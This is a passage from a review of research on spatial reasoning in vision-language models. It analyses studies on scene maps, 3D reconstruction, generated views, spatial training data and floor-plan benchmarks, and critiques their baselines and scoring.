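The results with the correct map are a problem for the explanation. The map contained the layout the model supposedly lacked, yet the model did no better than guessing when it had to answer at once, and got most questions wrong even when it could reason first. It evidently couldn't carry out the rotation and subtraction that a new viewpoint requires. The accuracy of the map also seems to have mattered little. When the model drew its own maps, only 7.4% of them had every pair of objects in the right relation, but it scored the same as with a correct map. (It still had the pictures in that case, so the comparison isn't exact.)

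Larger models, by contrast, could transform a written record of a scene, even though they could not build a good enough one from pictures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 95% in *Theory of Space* when given a correct map.

### Learning to draw the map first

Wang and colleagues then trained the same small model to draw a map before answering, using 10,000 examples with correct maps and worked reasoning. Afterwards they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward.

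| What the model learned to write | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well | Fully correct maps after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 52.7% | not tested | no map |
| Reasoning and answer | 55.4% | 59.1% | no map |
| Map and answer | 54.3% | not tested | 45.5% |
| Map, reasoning and answer | 57.8% | 61.3% | 35.3% |

The paper emphasises the total gain of 23.5 points, from 37.8% to 61.3%, but training on answers alone accounts for about 15 of those points. At either stage, the model trained to reason with a map scored only about 2 points higher than the one trained to reason without a map, a difference that could be due to chance. The model that drew the most accurate maps gave fewer correct answers than the one that drew worse maps and reasoned about them.

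In another version, the training maps always listed the objects in a consistent spatial order, such as clockwise. The share of fully correct maps rose to 73.8%, and the map's advantage over reasoning alone grew to about 7 points (60.8% against 53.5%). This is better evidence that a good map helps, but the researchers put less weight on it because a fixed order lets the model copy a pattern without working out the layout.

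### Connecting views and 3D data

In SpaceCast-Bench, Li and colleagues removed the pictures that connect the first view of a room to the last. Average accuracy across six models fell from 39.9% to 34.6% on compass directions, and by just under 2 points each in the camera's frame and in an object's frame. The connecting pictures may matter more here than MindCube's in-between views because they are often the only link between two groups of objects that never appear together.

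The researchers also gave the models 3D information about the room, either as a picture from above or as text. Both helped the general-purpose models, and the text helped more. The text raised commercial models' scores by about 31 points, as mentioned earlier, and open models' scores by 10.9 points on average, but it lowered the scores of models specialised in spatial tasks by 3.3 points. The information described the room before the change, so the models still had to work out the effect of moving the object or turning the room. Like the 95% scores in *Theory of Space*, the commercial models' large gain suggests that leading models can update a scene once they have an accurate record of it.

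An encoder that supplies 3D features doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Spatial-MLLM, a VLM with an added 3D encoder, scored 26.4% on SpaceCast-Bench, about the same as guessing. As GeoReader's results suggested, the language model still has to learn to use these features.

Chain of thought, which could let a model build a record of the scene in words, had no consistent effect on SpaceCast-Bench. It improved Qwen3.7-Plus's answers when the whole room turned, but worsened them on static questions and on changes to single objects. Qwen3-VL-4B showed the opposite pattern.

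### True camera positions

To merge several pictures into one scene, a model needs the relative positions and orientations of the cameras. Cao and colleagues tested how much this information matters using 100 questions from *Same Space or Not*, in which one of four pictures shows an altered room. GPT-6 Astra Pro originally answered 24 of them correctly.

That 24% is a poor baseline because the researchers chose the questions partly by how the model had answered them. The model scored 39.7% on the full benchmark, so it might well do better on this set on a second attempt without help. A fairer baseline is the score from a new run with a prompt that told the model to compare landmarks and check what each view should show.

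| Help | Correct | Correct with a valid explanation | Moved objects found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on comparing views | 40% | 23% | 4 |
| The same, describing the 3D layout first | 37% | 29% | 4 |
| The same advice and a list of the six kinds of change | 48% | 34% | 5 |
| Building a 3D reconstruction | 47% | 34% | 3 |
| The same advice and the true camera parameters | 61% | 48% | 14 |

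The camera parameters raised accuracy by 21 points over the advice alone, and nearly half of the additional correct answers were about moved objects. The parameters specify where each picture was taken from but include nothing about the furniture. Knowing the camera's position lets the model separate an object's movement from the camera's. This fits the poor results on combined camera movements, although those came from older models.

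In the reconstruction test, GPT-6 Astra had to build its own sparse 3D model of the room, at its highest reasoning setting and without the true camera parameters. It detected 9 of 12 deleted objects but only 3 of 20 moved ones. Errors in its camera estimates could explain the difference. If the estimated direction of a camera is off by 5 degrees, an object 3 metres away appears about 26 centimetres from its true position, so a chair that never moved may seem to have shifted. A reconstruction with such errors can still show that a chair is missing.

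Even with the true camera parameters, the model found only 7 of 18 rotated objects, and it did no better on mirrored rooms than with the advice alone. Perhaps it still could not tell which way an object was facing.

### Front, left and top views

In *3ViewSense*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of record, based on the way engineers draw a solid object from the front, the side and above without perspective. They argue that VLMs need to make such a record between seeing a picture and reasoning about it, and they tested the idea mainly on counting stacked blocks.

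Suppose a stack of three blocks stands at the front left of a 2 × 2 grid, with single blocks on the other three squares. In a photograph from the front, the stack may hide the block behind it. The three drawings determine the number of blocks:

- The front view shows a left column of height 3 and a right column of height 1, so neither square on the right can hold more than one block.
- The left view shows height 3 at the front and height 1 at the back, so neither square at the back can hold more than one.
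- The top view shows that all four squares are occupied, so the back and right-hand squares hold exactly one block each. The front-left square must hold three, for a total of six.

Not every arrangement can be worked out in this way, so the researchers kept only those that their three views determine uniquely.

They first gave existing models the picture together with a written description of the three views. Block-counting accuracy rose from 13.8% to 43.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 19.0% to 46.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 15.8% to 28.6% for GPT-5. Most of the seven open models gained less than 10 points, and GLM-4.1V-9B fell from 15.0% to 10.8%. An accurate description is enough to work out the count, so even the strongest models often failed to combine the views.

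Scores rose on questions about separate objects on a floor, from 57.4% to 93.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the description of these scenes lists the objects from left to right and from back to front, which comes close to stating the answer.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B to produce the views itself, in three stages:

1. The model learned from about 19,500 examples to turn a picture into written lists of what the front, left and top views would show.
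2. It learned from 21,000 worked examples to reason through the views in that order and combine them into an answer.
3. Reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions rewarded correct or nearly correct answers.

On new questions like those used in training, block-counting accuracy rose from 6.2% to 33.4% after the second stage and to about 95% after the third. On irregular piles from a game engine, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to between 33% and 39%, depending on how the third stage rewarded near misses. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the training scenes. The MindCube score rose from 27.2% to at most 38.9%, which is not far above guessing.

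To test whether the views helped, Zhan and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained another copy of the model on the second-stage questions with only the final answers. It scored 80.3% on the familiar kinds of scene, compared with 70.3% for a copy that also skipped the first stage but learned to reason through the views.

The results were reversed on two outside benchmarks, SPBench-SI and ViewSpatial. The answer-only model scored 1.3% and 7.2%, while the view-based model scored 21.2% and 34.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning through views transfers better. However, the original model had scored 22.2% and 35.5%, so the view-based model kept most of the original's ability but did not improve on it. A score as low as 1.3% also suggests that the answer-only model no longer answered in the required format.

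### Exploring a reconstructed room

The V2W system keeps the scene record outside the VLM. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Views to Worlds*, describe how it works:

1. Depth Anything 3, a 3D vision network, estimates the depth of every pixel and the pose of every camera.
2. Software converts each pixel into a 3D point. A pixel at (u, v) with depth D has camera coordinates p′ = D K⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ, where the matrix K contains the focal length and the centre of the picture. Its position in the world is then p = Rp′ + t.
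3. A VLM names the objects relevant to the question, and a segmentation model called SAM 3 outlines them in the pictures. The software attaches the names to the matching 3D points and uses the floor to work out which way is up.
4. The VLM that answers the question explores this world for up to four turns. It can turn, move or zoom and receive a rendered picture, or ask in words which objects are visible and how two cameras relate to each other.

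The researchers compared this with direct answers and with chain of thought on the MindCube subset, without any further training:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | V2W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.5% | 29.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.6% | 38.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.3% | 45.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.7% | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.3% | not reported | 61.7% |

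V2W beat chain of thought by 9 to 15 points in every model tested on both, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain its gains. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text answers alone raised the score to 41.4%, and the rendered pictures alone raised it to 38.5%.

Training made a larger difference. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on MindCube's training questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.8% without the reconstructed world and 90.8% with it. Of the total gain of 56 points, 40 came from training alone and 16 from adding the reconstructed world. The final score is close to the human average of 94.6% on this subset.

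In V2W, however, the VLM does not have to transform the scene. When it sends a command to turn left, the software calculates the new view, and when it queries how two cameras relate, the software returns the answer. The results show that a VLM can use a scene record that another program maintains. This is useful in practice, but it leaves open whether the VLM could maintain such a record itself.

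### Imagined views

MindJourney also adds an external program, but this one generates new views instead of measuring the scene. The program is a world model, here a video generator that, given a picture and a planned camera path, shows what the camera would see along the way.

The system starts from the original picture and tries short movements. In one illustration, it tries up to three 0.25-metre steps forward and up to three 10-degree turns to either side, which gives nine new views. The VLM rates how much each view helps with the question and whether it is worth exploring further. The system repeats the search from the most promising views, then has the VLM answer using the original picture and the most helpful views.

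Yang and colleagues tested this on SAT-Real, which has 150 questions about real images, many of them involving movement. With their own generator, GPT-4o's score rose from 60.3% to 68.0%, GPT-4.1's from 67.3% to 82.6%, InternVL3-14B's from 59.3% to 65.3% and OpenAI o1's from 74.6% to 84.7%.

The gains for individual models are uncertain. *Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment with InternVL3-14B. Without generated views, the model scored 41.3%, 18 points less than Yang and colleagues had reported. That difference is three times the gain reported for this model in the original study.

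They also replaced the VLM's choice of views with a random choice. After one round of search, random views gave 63.3–66.0%, depending on how many the system kept, and chosen views gave 63.3–67.3%, so the VLM was little better than chance at recognising which views would help. Having it make specific claims about each view and then check them worked better, at 65.3–72.7%. None of these methods gave a consistent gain on MMSI-Bench.

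*World2VLM* (2026), by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, describes a way to use the generator only during training. The generator takes a picture and a camera movement and produces the view at the end of the path. Software turns each pair of pictures into forward and inverse questions. For a forward question, the VLM is given the movement and must predict, for example, whether a television will still be visible or where in the picture it will be. For an inverse question, it is given both pictures and must work out how the camera moved. After training on about 100,000 such examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,000, the VLM answers without the generator.

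This method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on SAT-Real from 44.7% to 72.7% when it used a generator called Stable Virtual Camera. The model's score on MindCube rose only from 29.3% to 34.9%, or to 36.9% with a different generator, while guessing gives about 32%. Before reinforcement learning, training on both forward and inverse questions gave a higher average over four benchmarks (46.8%) than training on forward questions alone (43.4%) or inverse questions alone (41.5%). But the main comparison is with the untrained model, which scored 36.6%, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from imagined views and how much from practising on many spatial questions.

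### How a wrong view makes an answer worse

Zhang and colleagues also tried a MindJourney-style search with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The generated views raised its scores on three benchmarks by 5 to 12 points but lowered its score on SAT-Real from 44.7% to 31.3%.

This can happen when the generator misjudges depth. If it mistook the lamp in the first section's example for a larger one further away, its picture for the viewer facing east would show the lamp to the left of the table instead of directly behind it. The generator also has to invent whatever the furniture hides. The VLM then receives this guesswork as a clear picture, with nothing to distinguish it from a photograph.

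Generated views can also lack the information needed to answer a question. MindJourney's generator moves a camera through an otherwise still scene, so it can't show how an object moved. With Stable Virtual Camera as the generator, o1's score on SAT-Real's questions about moving objects fell from 82.6% to 65.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 questions, so the drop would be four answers.

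Li and colleagues tested this more directly in SpaceCast-Bench by giving models generated pictures or a video of the room after the described change. These helped much less, and less consistently, than 3D data about the original room. They also inspected the generated pictures for 600 questions about changes to single objects. When a model answered wrongly, the pictures had faults such as missing or deformed objects and wrong scale in 80.3% of cases with Qwen-Image-Edit and 38.3% with GPT-image-2.

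These figures would be stronger evidence if they included the fault rate for correct answers. If four in five of Qwen-Image-Edit's pictures were faulty whether the answer was right or wrong, the faults might not have caused the errors. But most of the wrong answers with GPT-image-2 came with pictures that had no such fault, so better generators alone would not solve the problem. The models also have to relate the new picture to the original ones.

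### What help from a map can show

Even if a map improves a model's answers, the lack of one may not have caused the original errors. A map would also help a model whose encoder had lost the depth of the scene, or one whose image vectors contained every position in a form that its language model couldn't use. In both cases, the map lets the model skip the step that failed. The gains from 3D data in SpaceCast-Bench and from V2W therefore fit all three explanations described so far.

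The tests still narrow down what a missing scene model could mean. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did poorly even with a correct map, so it lacked the ability to transform a record of the scene, whether or not it had one. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did very well with a correct map, so they lacked an accurate record. Much of GPT-6 Astra Pro's difficulty with moved objects came from not knowing how the cameras were placed.

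Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on CVT-Bench's coherence test also count against the claim that models never form a scene record. Its answers about a single synthetic scene were nearly always consistent with one arrangement of objects, which would be unlikely if it worked out each answer separately from cues in the picture. The model seems able to keep track of a few objects on a flat surface, perhaps by writing out their layout as it reasons, but it seems to lose that layout when it has to handle many scenes.

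## Fourth explanation: too little spatial training data

This explanation holds that VLMs do badly at working out other viewpoints because their training contains too few spatial examples, not because their design prevents it. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, who suspected the training data rather than the architecture. Ogezi and Shi later found few spatial relations in the datasets they examined. Mallahnezhad and colleagues point out that this work does not rule out other causes, such as the architecture or the training objective.

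Captions teach little about viewpoint. Someone who posts a photograph of a living room may write "our new lamp", but has no reason to add that the lamp would be on the left for a person sitting across the room. Web pictures also rarely come with a camera pose, a depth map or a second view of the same place. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that even public datasets made for spatial training mostly cover sizes, distances and simple relations, with few questions about other viewpoints.

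If this explanation is right, training a model on more spatial examples should improve it without any change to its design. The improvement should also carry over to questions unlike those in the training data.

### From a scanned room to a training question

Writing millions of spatial questions by hand is impractical, so researchers generate them from 3D scans of real rooms. A scan contains ordinary photographs, the camera pose and depth map for each one, and a 3D model of the room with labelled objects. Li and colleagues used such scans for both SpaceCast-Bench and its training questions. Their software works roughly as follows:

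1. It picks the objects for a question and finds photographs that show them.
2. If the question involves an imagined change, it makes the change in the 3D model. It rejects moves that would push an object out of the room or into another object.
3. It calculates the answer. For a direction, it measures the offset between two objects along the axes of the required frame and rounds the result to one of eight directions. For visibility, it traces straight lines from the camera to points on the object and checks whether anything blocks them.
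4. It discards close calls, such as a distance within 10 cm of the boundary between two answers.
5. It fills the names of the objects into a template and adds wrong options.

The software calculates answers from the exact geometry, but the VLM sees only the photographs and the question, and must learn to answer from those. The software generated 12,249 training questions from 54 rooms. Its answers are sometimes wrong. When people checked the benchmark questions, which the same software generated, they corrected 157 answers, or about 4%.

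Simulated homes are another source, since their geometry is known exactly. For ordinary web videos, software has to estimate the objects and depths first. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, combined all three kinds of source in a set of 590,667 questions called VSI-590K. They also fine-tuned the same model on each source separately and tested it on VSI-Bench, the benchmark of indoor videos. These are some of the results:

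| Training data | Questions | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No spatial questions | 0 | 28.5 |
| ScanNet++ (real scans) | 138,701 | 56.3 |
| ScanNet (real scans) | 92,145 | 56.3 |
| ARKitScenes (real scans) | 57,816 | 51.0 |
| Hypersim (rendered pictures) | 176,774 | 45.6 |
| ProcTHOR (simulated videos) | 20,092 | 36.4 |
| YouTube room tours | 20,100 | 32.5 |
| All ten sources | 590,667 | 63.2 |

Hypersim has three times as many questions as ARKitScenes but helped less, so the number of questions alone does not determine how much a dataset helps. The real scans may have an advantage because VSI-Bench uses some of the same collections, including ScanNet, although it uses different rooms.

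### Practising a benchmark's own tasks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on their 12,249 questions, which cover all 16 task types in SpaceCast-Bench but none of its rooms. They kept the vision encoder frozen. The model's score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model they tested without this training, scored 58.0%.

Two of the 16 task types account for almost 10 of the 32 points gained. In both, the model has to imagine being one object and facing another, either in the original room or after the room has turned. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about 6% on each, far below chance. After training, it scored 89% and 80%. The low initial scores suggest that the model consistently misread these questions, so it may have learned what they meant as well as how to solve them.

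The training helped less with changes to a single object. The average score on those questions rose from 33.7% to 54.0%, but the trained model still scored 40% to 45% on four of the seven task types.

On six other benchmarks, the average score rose from 33.5% to 38.1%. The largest gain was on DSI-Bench (37.3% to 47.4%), which tests whether models can tell an object's movement from the camera's. The score on MindCube fell slightly, from 31.2% to 30.8%. Four of the six tests used fewer than 300 questions, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Some of the improvement seems to have transferred, but most of it was specific to the tasks the model was trained on.

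Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 questions from *Same Space or Not*, showing each one with the pictures in four different orders. They then tested it on 201 questions about other rooms. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when the model learned from the answers alone, and to 41.8% when it also learned from explanations of what had changed.

The first gain is weak evidence, because always choosing the most common letter would have scored 29.4%. Cao and colleagues also gave the trained models each test question in four orders. The model trained on answers alone got 3.0% of questions right in all four orders, and the model trained with explanations got 11.9%. If each model had answered the four versions independently at its average accuracy, the figures would have been about 1.6% and 2.3%. The explanations therefore seem to have taught the model to solve some questions reliably,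 though not many.

### Millions of examples

Cai and colleagues trained existing models on far more data, about 8 million examples, without changing the models' architecture. The examples came from public datasets and 4.5 million new questions, many of them about other viewpoints. The team calls the trained models SenseNova-SI. The table shows how the version built on InternVL3-8B improved with more data.

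| Training examples | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 28.0% | 41.5% |
| 1 million | 56.3 | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| 2 million | 60.3 | 39.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 million | 62.7 | 41.9% | 83.9% |
| 8 million | 68.7 | 43.3% | 85.6% |

The most impressive-looking gain, on MindCube, came after training on data that included MindCube's own training questions. Without any pictures, the fully trained model scored 52.5% on MindCube, where guessing would give 33%, so it had evidently learned patterns in the questions. It scored another 33 points higher with the pictures.

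MMSI-Bench is a better test because its questions are handwritten. Doubling the data from 1 million examples added 3.6 points, the next doubling added 2.3, and the one after that added 1.4. Even if every further doubling added 1.4 points, the model would need about 38 more doublings to reach the human score of 97.2%. Cai and colleagues doubt that more data alone will bring models to the human level.

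To see how much the models learned from the text of the questions, the researchers trained InternVL3-8B on 800,000 of the examples with and without the pictures:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with pictures | Trained on text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 38.5 | 53.8 | 42.4 |
| MindCube (subset) | 41.5% | 56.9% | 44.2% |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0% | 36.4% | 28.2% |

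Text alone produced over 40% of the gain on VSI-Bench but almost none of the 8-point gain on MMSI-Bench. The MMSI-Bench gain is therefore good evidence that the model learned something about interpreting scenes from the examples.

The type of question also mattered. Training on over a million questions about other viewpoints improved performance on that skill by 84% relative to the starting score, while training on a similarly large set of questions about simple relations lowered it by 19%. This supports the idea that ordinary spatial descriptions, even in large numbers, do not teach a model to change viewpoint.

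But different models learned very different amounts from the same data. InternVL3-2B scored almost as high as the 8-billion-parameter version on VSI-Bench after training (63.7 against 68.8), but its MindCube score rose only from 37.5% to 41.8%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn viewpoint changes. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Bagel, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached only 46.8% on MindCube.

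Yang, Huang and colleagues trained Cambrian-S-7B on VSI-590K and general video data, and it scored 67.5 on VSI-Bench and 59.9 on the debiased version. They also fine-tuned a version whose language model had never trained on pictures, and it scored 57.2 on VSI-Bench, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51.5. This result suggests caution about the 67.5. VSI-Bench may be unusually easy to learn, partly because of the predictable answers that Brown and colleagues found in it.

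Yang and colleagues argue that data alone is not enough, mainly because Cambrian-S fails on long videos. In one test, the model must recall where an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, appeared in a series of room tours. Its score fell from 38.3% on 10-minute videos to 6.0% on one-hour videos and 0% on two-hour videos. However, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) reports that a simple program came close to a perfect score on this test by processing each frame separately, with no language model or long-term memory. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of poor spatial reasoning, because the model may just be unable to find the relevant frames in a long video.

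### When specialised models meet unfamiliar questions

The strongest evidence against the data explanation comes from SpaceCast-Bench. Li and colleagues tested six existing models trained specifically for spatial tasks, including versions of SenseNova-SI and Cambrian-S. These spatial models scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, where guessing gives 25.9%. The general-purpose open models scored between 30.4% and 39.3%.

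Li and colleagues conclude that existing spatial training does not carry over to imagined changes. But at least three of the six models also scored near chance when nothing in the room changed (24.6% to 25.7%, against 23.8% for guessing), so their difficulty was not specific to imagining a change.

The comparison also doesn't show that spatial training made the models worse. Most of the general-purpose open models belong to the newer Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, while Cambrian-S, for example, uses a Qwen2.5 language model. A fair comparison would include the models that the specialised ones started from, which Li and colleagues did not test.

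Cai and colleagues made this kind of comparison by fine-tuning InternVL3-8B separately on each of ten datasets. VSI-590K raised its VSI-Bench score from 42.1 to 64.0 but lowered its MindCube score from 41.5% to 26.7%, which is below chance. None of the ten datasets improved the MindCube score, and none raised the MMSI-Bench score by more than one point. Even the full mixture of 8 million examples lowered some models' scores on some tests. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's MindCube score from 29.4% to 73.8%, but lowered its score on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, from 66.7% to 61.9%.

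Some specialised models seem to have learned little beyond the form of the questions. Cai and colleagues tested the small model trained on MindCube's answers alone, and it scored 51.7% with the pictures and 50.7% without them. Most of the 15-point gain reported for this training therefore probably came from patterns in the text. On MMSI-Bench the same model scored 1.7%, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests that it no longer answered in the required format.

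Other studies support this. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tested models on written descriptions of scenes and found that specialised spatial models generally did no better than general models of the same size, and often did worse. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the order of the answer options doubled the apparent gain from spatial training for one model and hid the gain entirely for another. Training can also reinforce visual shortcuts. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that two common benchmarks consist mostly of examples that fit the usual cues of perspective, so a model could do well by relying on cues such as an object's height in the picture.

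### New rooms, new questions and new tasks

Claims that a trained model "generalises" can mean quite different things, depending on what the researchers kept out of the training data.

| What is new in the test | What a good score rules out | What the model may still have learned |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms | Remembering particular rooms | A separate method for each template |
| The wording or answer format | Dependence on one template | A skill that works only for practised tasks |
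| The task itself | A separate method for each practised task | A shortcut that happens to work for both tasks |

The large gains on SpaceCast-Bench and the gains on *Same Space or Not* are of the first kind, because the models were tested in new rooms on types of question they had practised. SenseNova-SI's improvement on MMSI-Bench is closer to the second kind, because the handwritten questions differ from the templates but require many of the same skills.

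Cambrian-S offers a test of the third kind. VSI-590K has no questions about planning a route through a home, but fine-tuning on it raised one model's score on such questions in VSI-Bench from 24.6% to 36.6%. The final 7-billion-parameter version of Cambrian-S scored 41.8%, while the three smaller versions scored between 25.8% and 29.9%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (28.4%). The transfer therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

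Two other studies found moderate transfer to outside benchmarks. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 12 points on three of them, including OmniSpatial and SPACE, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on up to 50,000 spatial examples, and most of the gain on outside benchmarks had already appeared at 10,000. These examples included written reasoning from a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max. The training also raised the score on a general visual-puzzle benchmark by 7.9 points, so the model may have learned better reasoning habits as well as spatial skills.

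Transfer can also fail between tasks that look very similar. The questions in *Sophon* show blue dots and red dots in the same pattern, and the model has to determine, for example, which way to move the red dots to line them up with the blue ones. Training only on dots on a square grid did not improve performance on a circular grid.

### Missing data or a missing mechanism

Better scores after training do not show what the model lacked before. It may have been unable to change viewpoint and learned how from the examples. It may already have had the ability and learned when to use it. Or it may have learned a separate rule for each type of question.

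Some models need relatively few examples to improve. In *Sophon*, training on about 1,000 examples covering all the question types raised open models from roughly 50% to the level of the leading commercial models, which scored 77% to 83%. The information that probes could recover from the vision encoder hardly changed. Training only the early and middle layers of the language model produced almost all of the gain, while training only the last layers produced little or none. The researchers conclude that the models already had the information and learned to route it to the answer. BedBench's model needed only 800 examples for fine-tuning, which suggests something similar. If this is right, models may need a few well-chosen examples more than millions of new ones. But dots on a flat grid involve neither depth nor a new viewpoint, so this may not hold for rooms.

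A more direct test would keep the wording of the questions the same but test a model on geometry it wasn't trained on. SpaceCast-Bench has questions in which an object circles another by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. Researchers could train a model on the 90- and 180-degree questions and test it on the 45- and 135-degree ones. A model that had learned to rotate positions should do well on all four angles, while one that had learned to swap left and right, or front and back, should fail on the new angles. None of the training studies described here reports such a test.

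Researchers could also train models with different designs on the same data. If an ordinary VLM stops improving while one with a built-in 3D record does not, that would suggest that the ordinary VLM lacks a mechanism. SenseNova-SI's flattening curve does not show whether this is so, because millions of template questions about a limited set of scanned rooms may add less and less new information.

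The V2W system from the previous section comes closest to this comparison. Trained on the same questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 16 points higher on MindCube with the reconstructed world than without it. The training questions alone evidently did not give the model everything it needed. The researchers did not test whether more questions, or more varied ones, would have closed the gap.

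## Whether the newest general models have closed the gap

Most of the scores reported so far are for models that their makers have since replaced. On 6 September 2026, Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on X that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that GPT-6 Astra had ended that lead. A Chinese news item, IT之家's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), reports the post and a similar view from an independent tester. Earlier language models had always made mistakes on the tester's own spatial test, but Astra got everything right.

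A perfect score on questions that every model used to fail is good evidence of a large improvement. But one person's questions cover only a small part of spatial reasoning, so the score can't show that models have caught up with people in general.

Benchmark papers from October 2026 still report large gaps, though not all of them are relevant to Power's claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on SpaceCast-Bench, and the open model Gemma 4 31B scored highest on BedBench's colour counting. Neither result shows what that autumn's strongest models can do. *Same Space or Not* is more relevant because it tested GPT-6 Astra Pro, a version of the model Power praised. Astra Pro picked out the altered room 39.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people.

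### Floor plans from photographs

The best evidence for Power's side comes from another company's model. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests whether AI agents can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. The plan shows the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. The agent works through 50 apartments in a row and keeps a notepad, so it can use what it learned from one apartment in the next.

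The task requires a model to relate many views, some of which barely overlap. A photograph of the kitchen and one of the hall may share only a doorway, seen from opposite sides.

A score of 0 is what random plans would get, and 1 is perfect. These were the scores in late October 2026:

| Series | Scores by version |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 Flash 0; 3.1 Pro 0.265; 3.5 Flash 0.336; 3.6 Flash 0.312; 3.8 Flash 0.386; 4 Argon 0.544; 4 Carbon 0.586 |
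| GPT | 5.4 0.271; 5.5 0.362; 5.6 Sol 0.336; 6 Sol 0.369; 6 Astra 0.497 |
| Claude Opus | 4.7 0.245; 4.8 0.145; 5 0.304; 5.5 0.512 |
| Claude Fable | 5 0.386; 5.1 0.419 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6 0.067; 5 0.249; 5.5 0.393 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 0; 5.5 0.330 |
| Grok | 4.20 and 4.3 0; 4.5 0.273; 4.6 0.332; 4.7 0.325 |
| Kimi | K2.6 0.039; K3 0.295 |
| People | 0.586 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 0.362, when the benchmark came out. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had tied with people. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the successive record scores and found a gain of about 0.04 a month. Within a series, newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5.

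Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best scores on CVT-Bench and on most of the tasks in MindEdit-Bench, got less than half of Gemini 4 Carbon's score here, so the results of those two benchmarks may already be out of date for the strongest models. But Gemini 3 Flash came second on SpaceCast-Bench and did no better than random here, so a model's score on one spatial benchmark can be a poor guide to its score on another.

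### What the floor-plan score leaves out

Andon Labs treats each plan as a graph, in which rooms are points and doorways are the lines between them. The score has six parts:

| What the software compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Which rooms connect to which | 50% |
| How many doors each room has | 20% |
| How densely connected the whole plan is | 10% |
| Number of rooms | 10% |
| Number of doors | 5% |
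| Orientation | 5% |

The first part uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections found in both plans divided by the number found in either. Suppose an apartment has a hall that opens into a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, and the kitchen opens off the living room. If a model draws the kitchen opening off the hall instead, the two plans share three of five distinct connections, for a similarity of 0.6, even though the model's plan has the right number of rooms and doors. According to Andon Labs, all the models it initially tested scored about 90% on the number of rooms, but the weaker ones did worse on the connections.

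A model can do well on most of this score without knowing where the rooms are. If a plan puts a bedroom on the wrong side of the hall but keeps its door to the hall, every connection is still correct. Models also have to show the rooms' relative sizes, but the score doesn't measure them.

The scoring also ignores rotations and reflections of the whole plan. Ignoring rotation is reasonable, because indoor photographs rarely show which way is north. Ignoring reflection is harder to justify, because the photographs do show whether the kitchen is on the left or the right as someone comes through the front door. A model that draws the whole plan as a mirror image gets left and right wrong but loses no points.

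The human score is also uncertain, because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those 12 may have been easier or harder than the rest. If scores for single apartments had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 12 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would then also be too close to the human score to tell which is higher, and Gemini 4 Carbon could be clearly ahead of people or clearly behind them.

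Practice may have helped the models more than it helped people. Andon Labs reports that the best models use the notepad to build up knowledge of typical apartment layouts. By the fortieth apartment, a model has had more practice than any human participant could have had. It may also have learned that bathrooms usually open off halls, which would let it guess some connections without working out how the photographs fit together. The random baseline doesn't control for this. A better baseline would be the score of an agent that knows the typical layouts but never sees the photographs.

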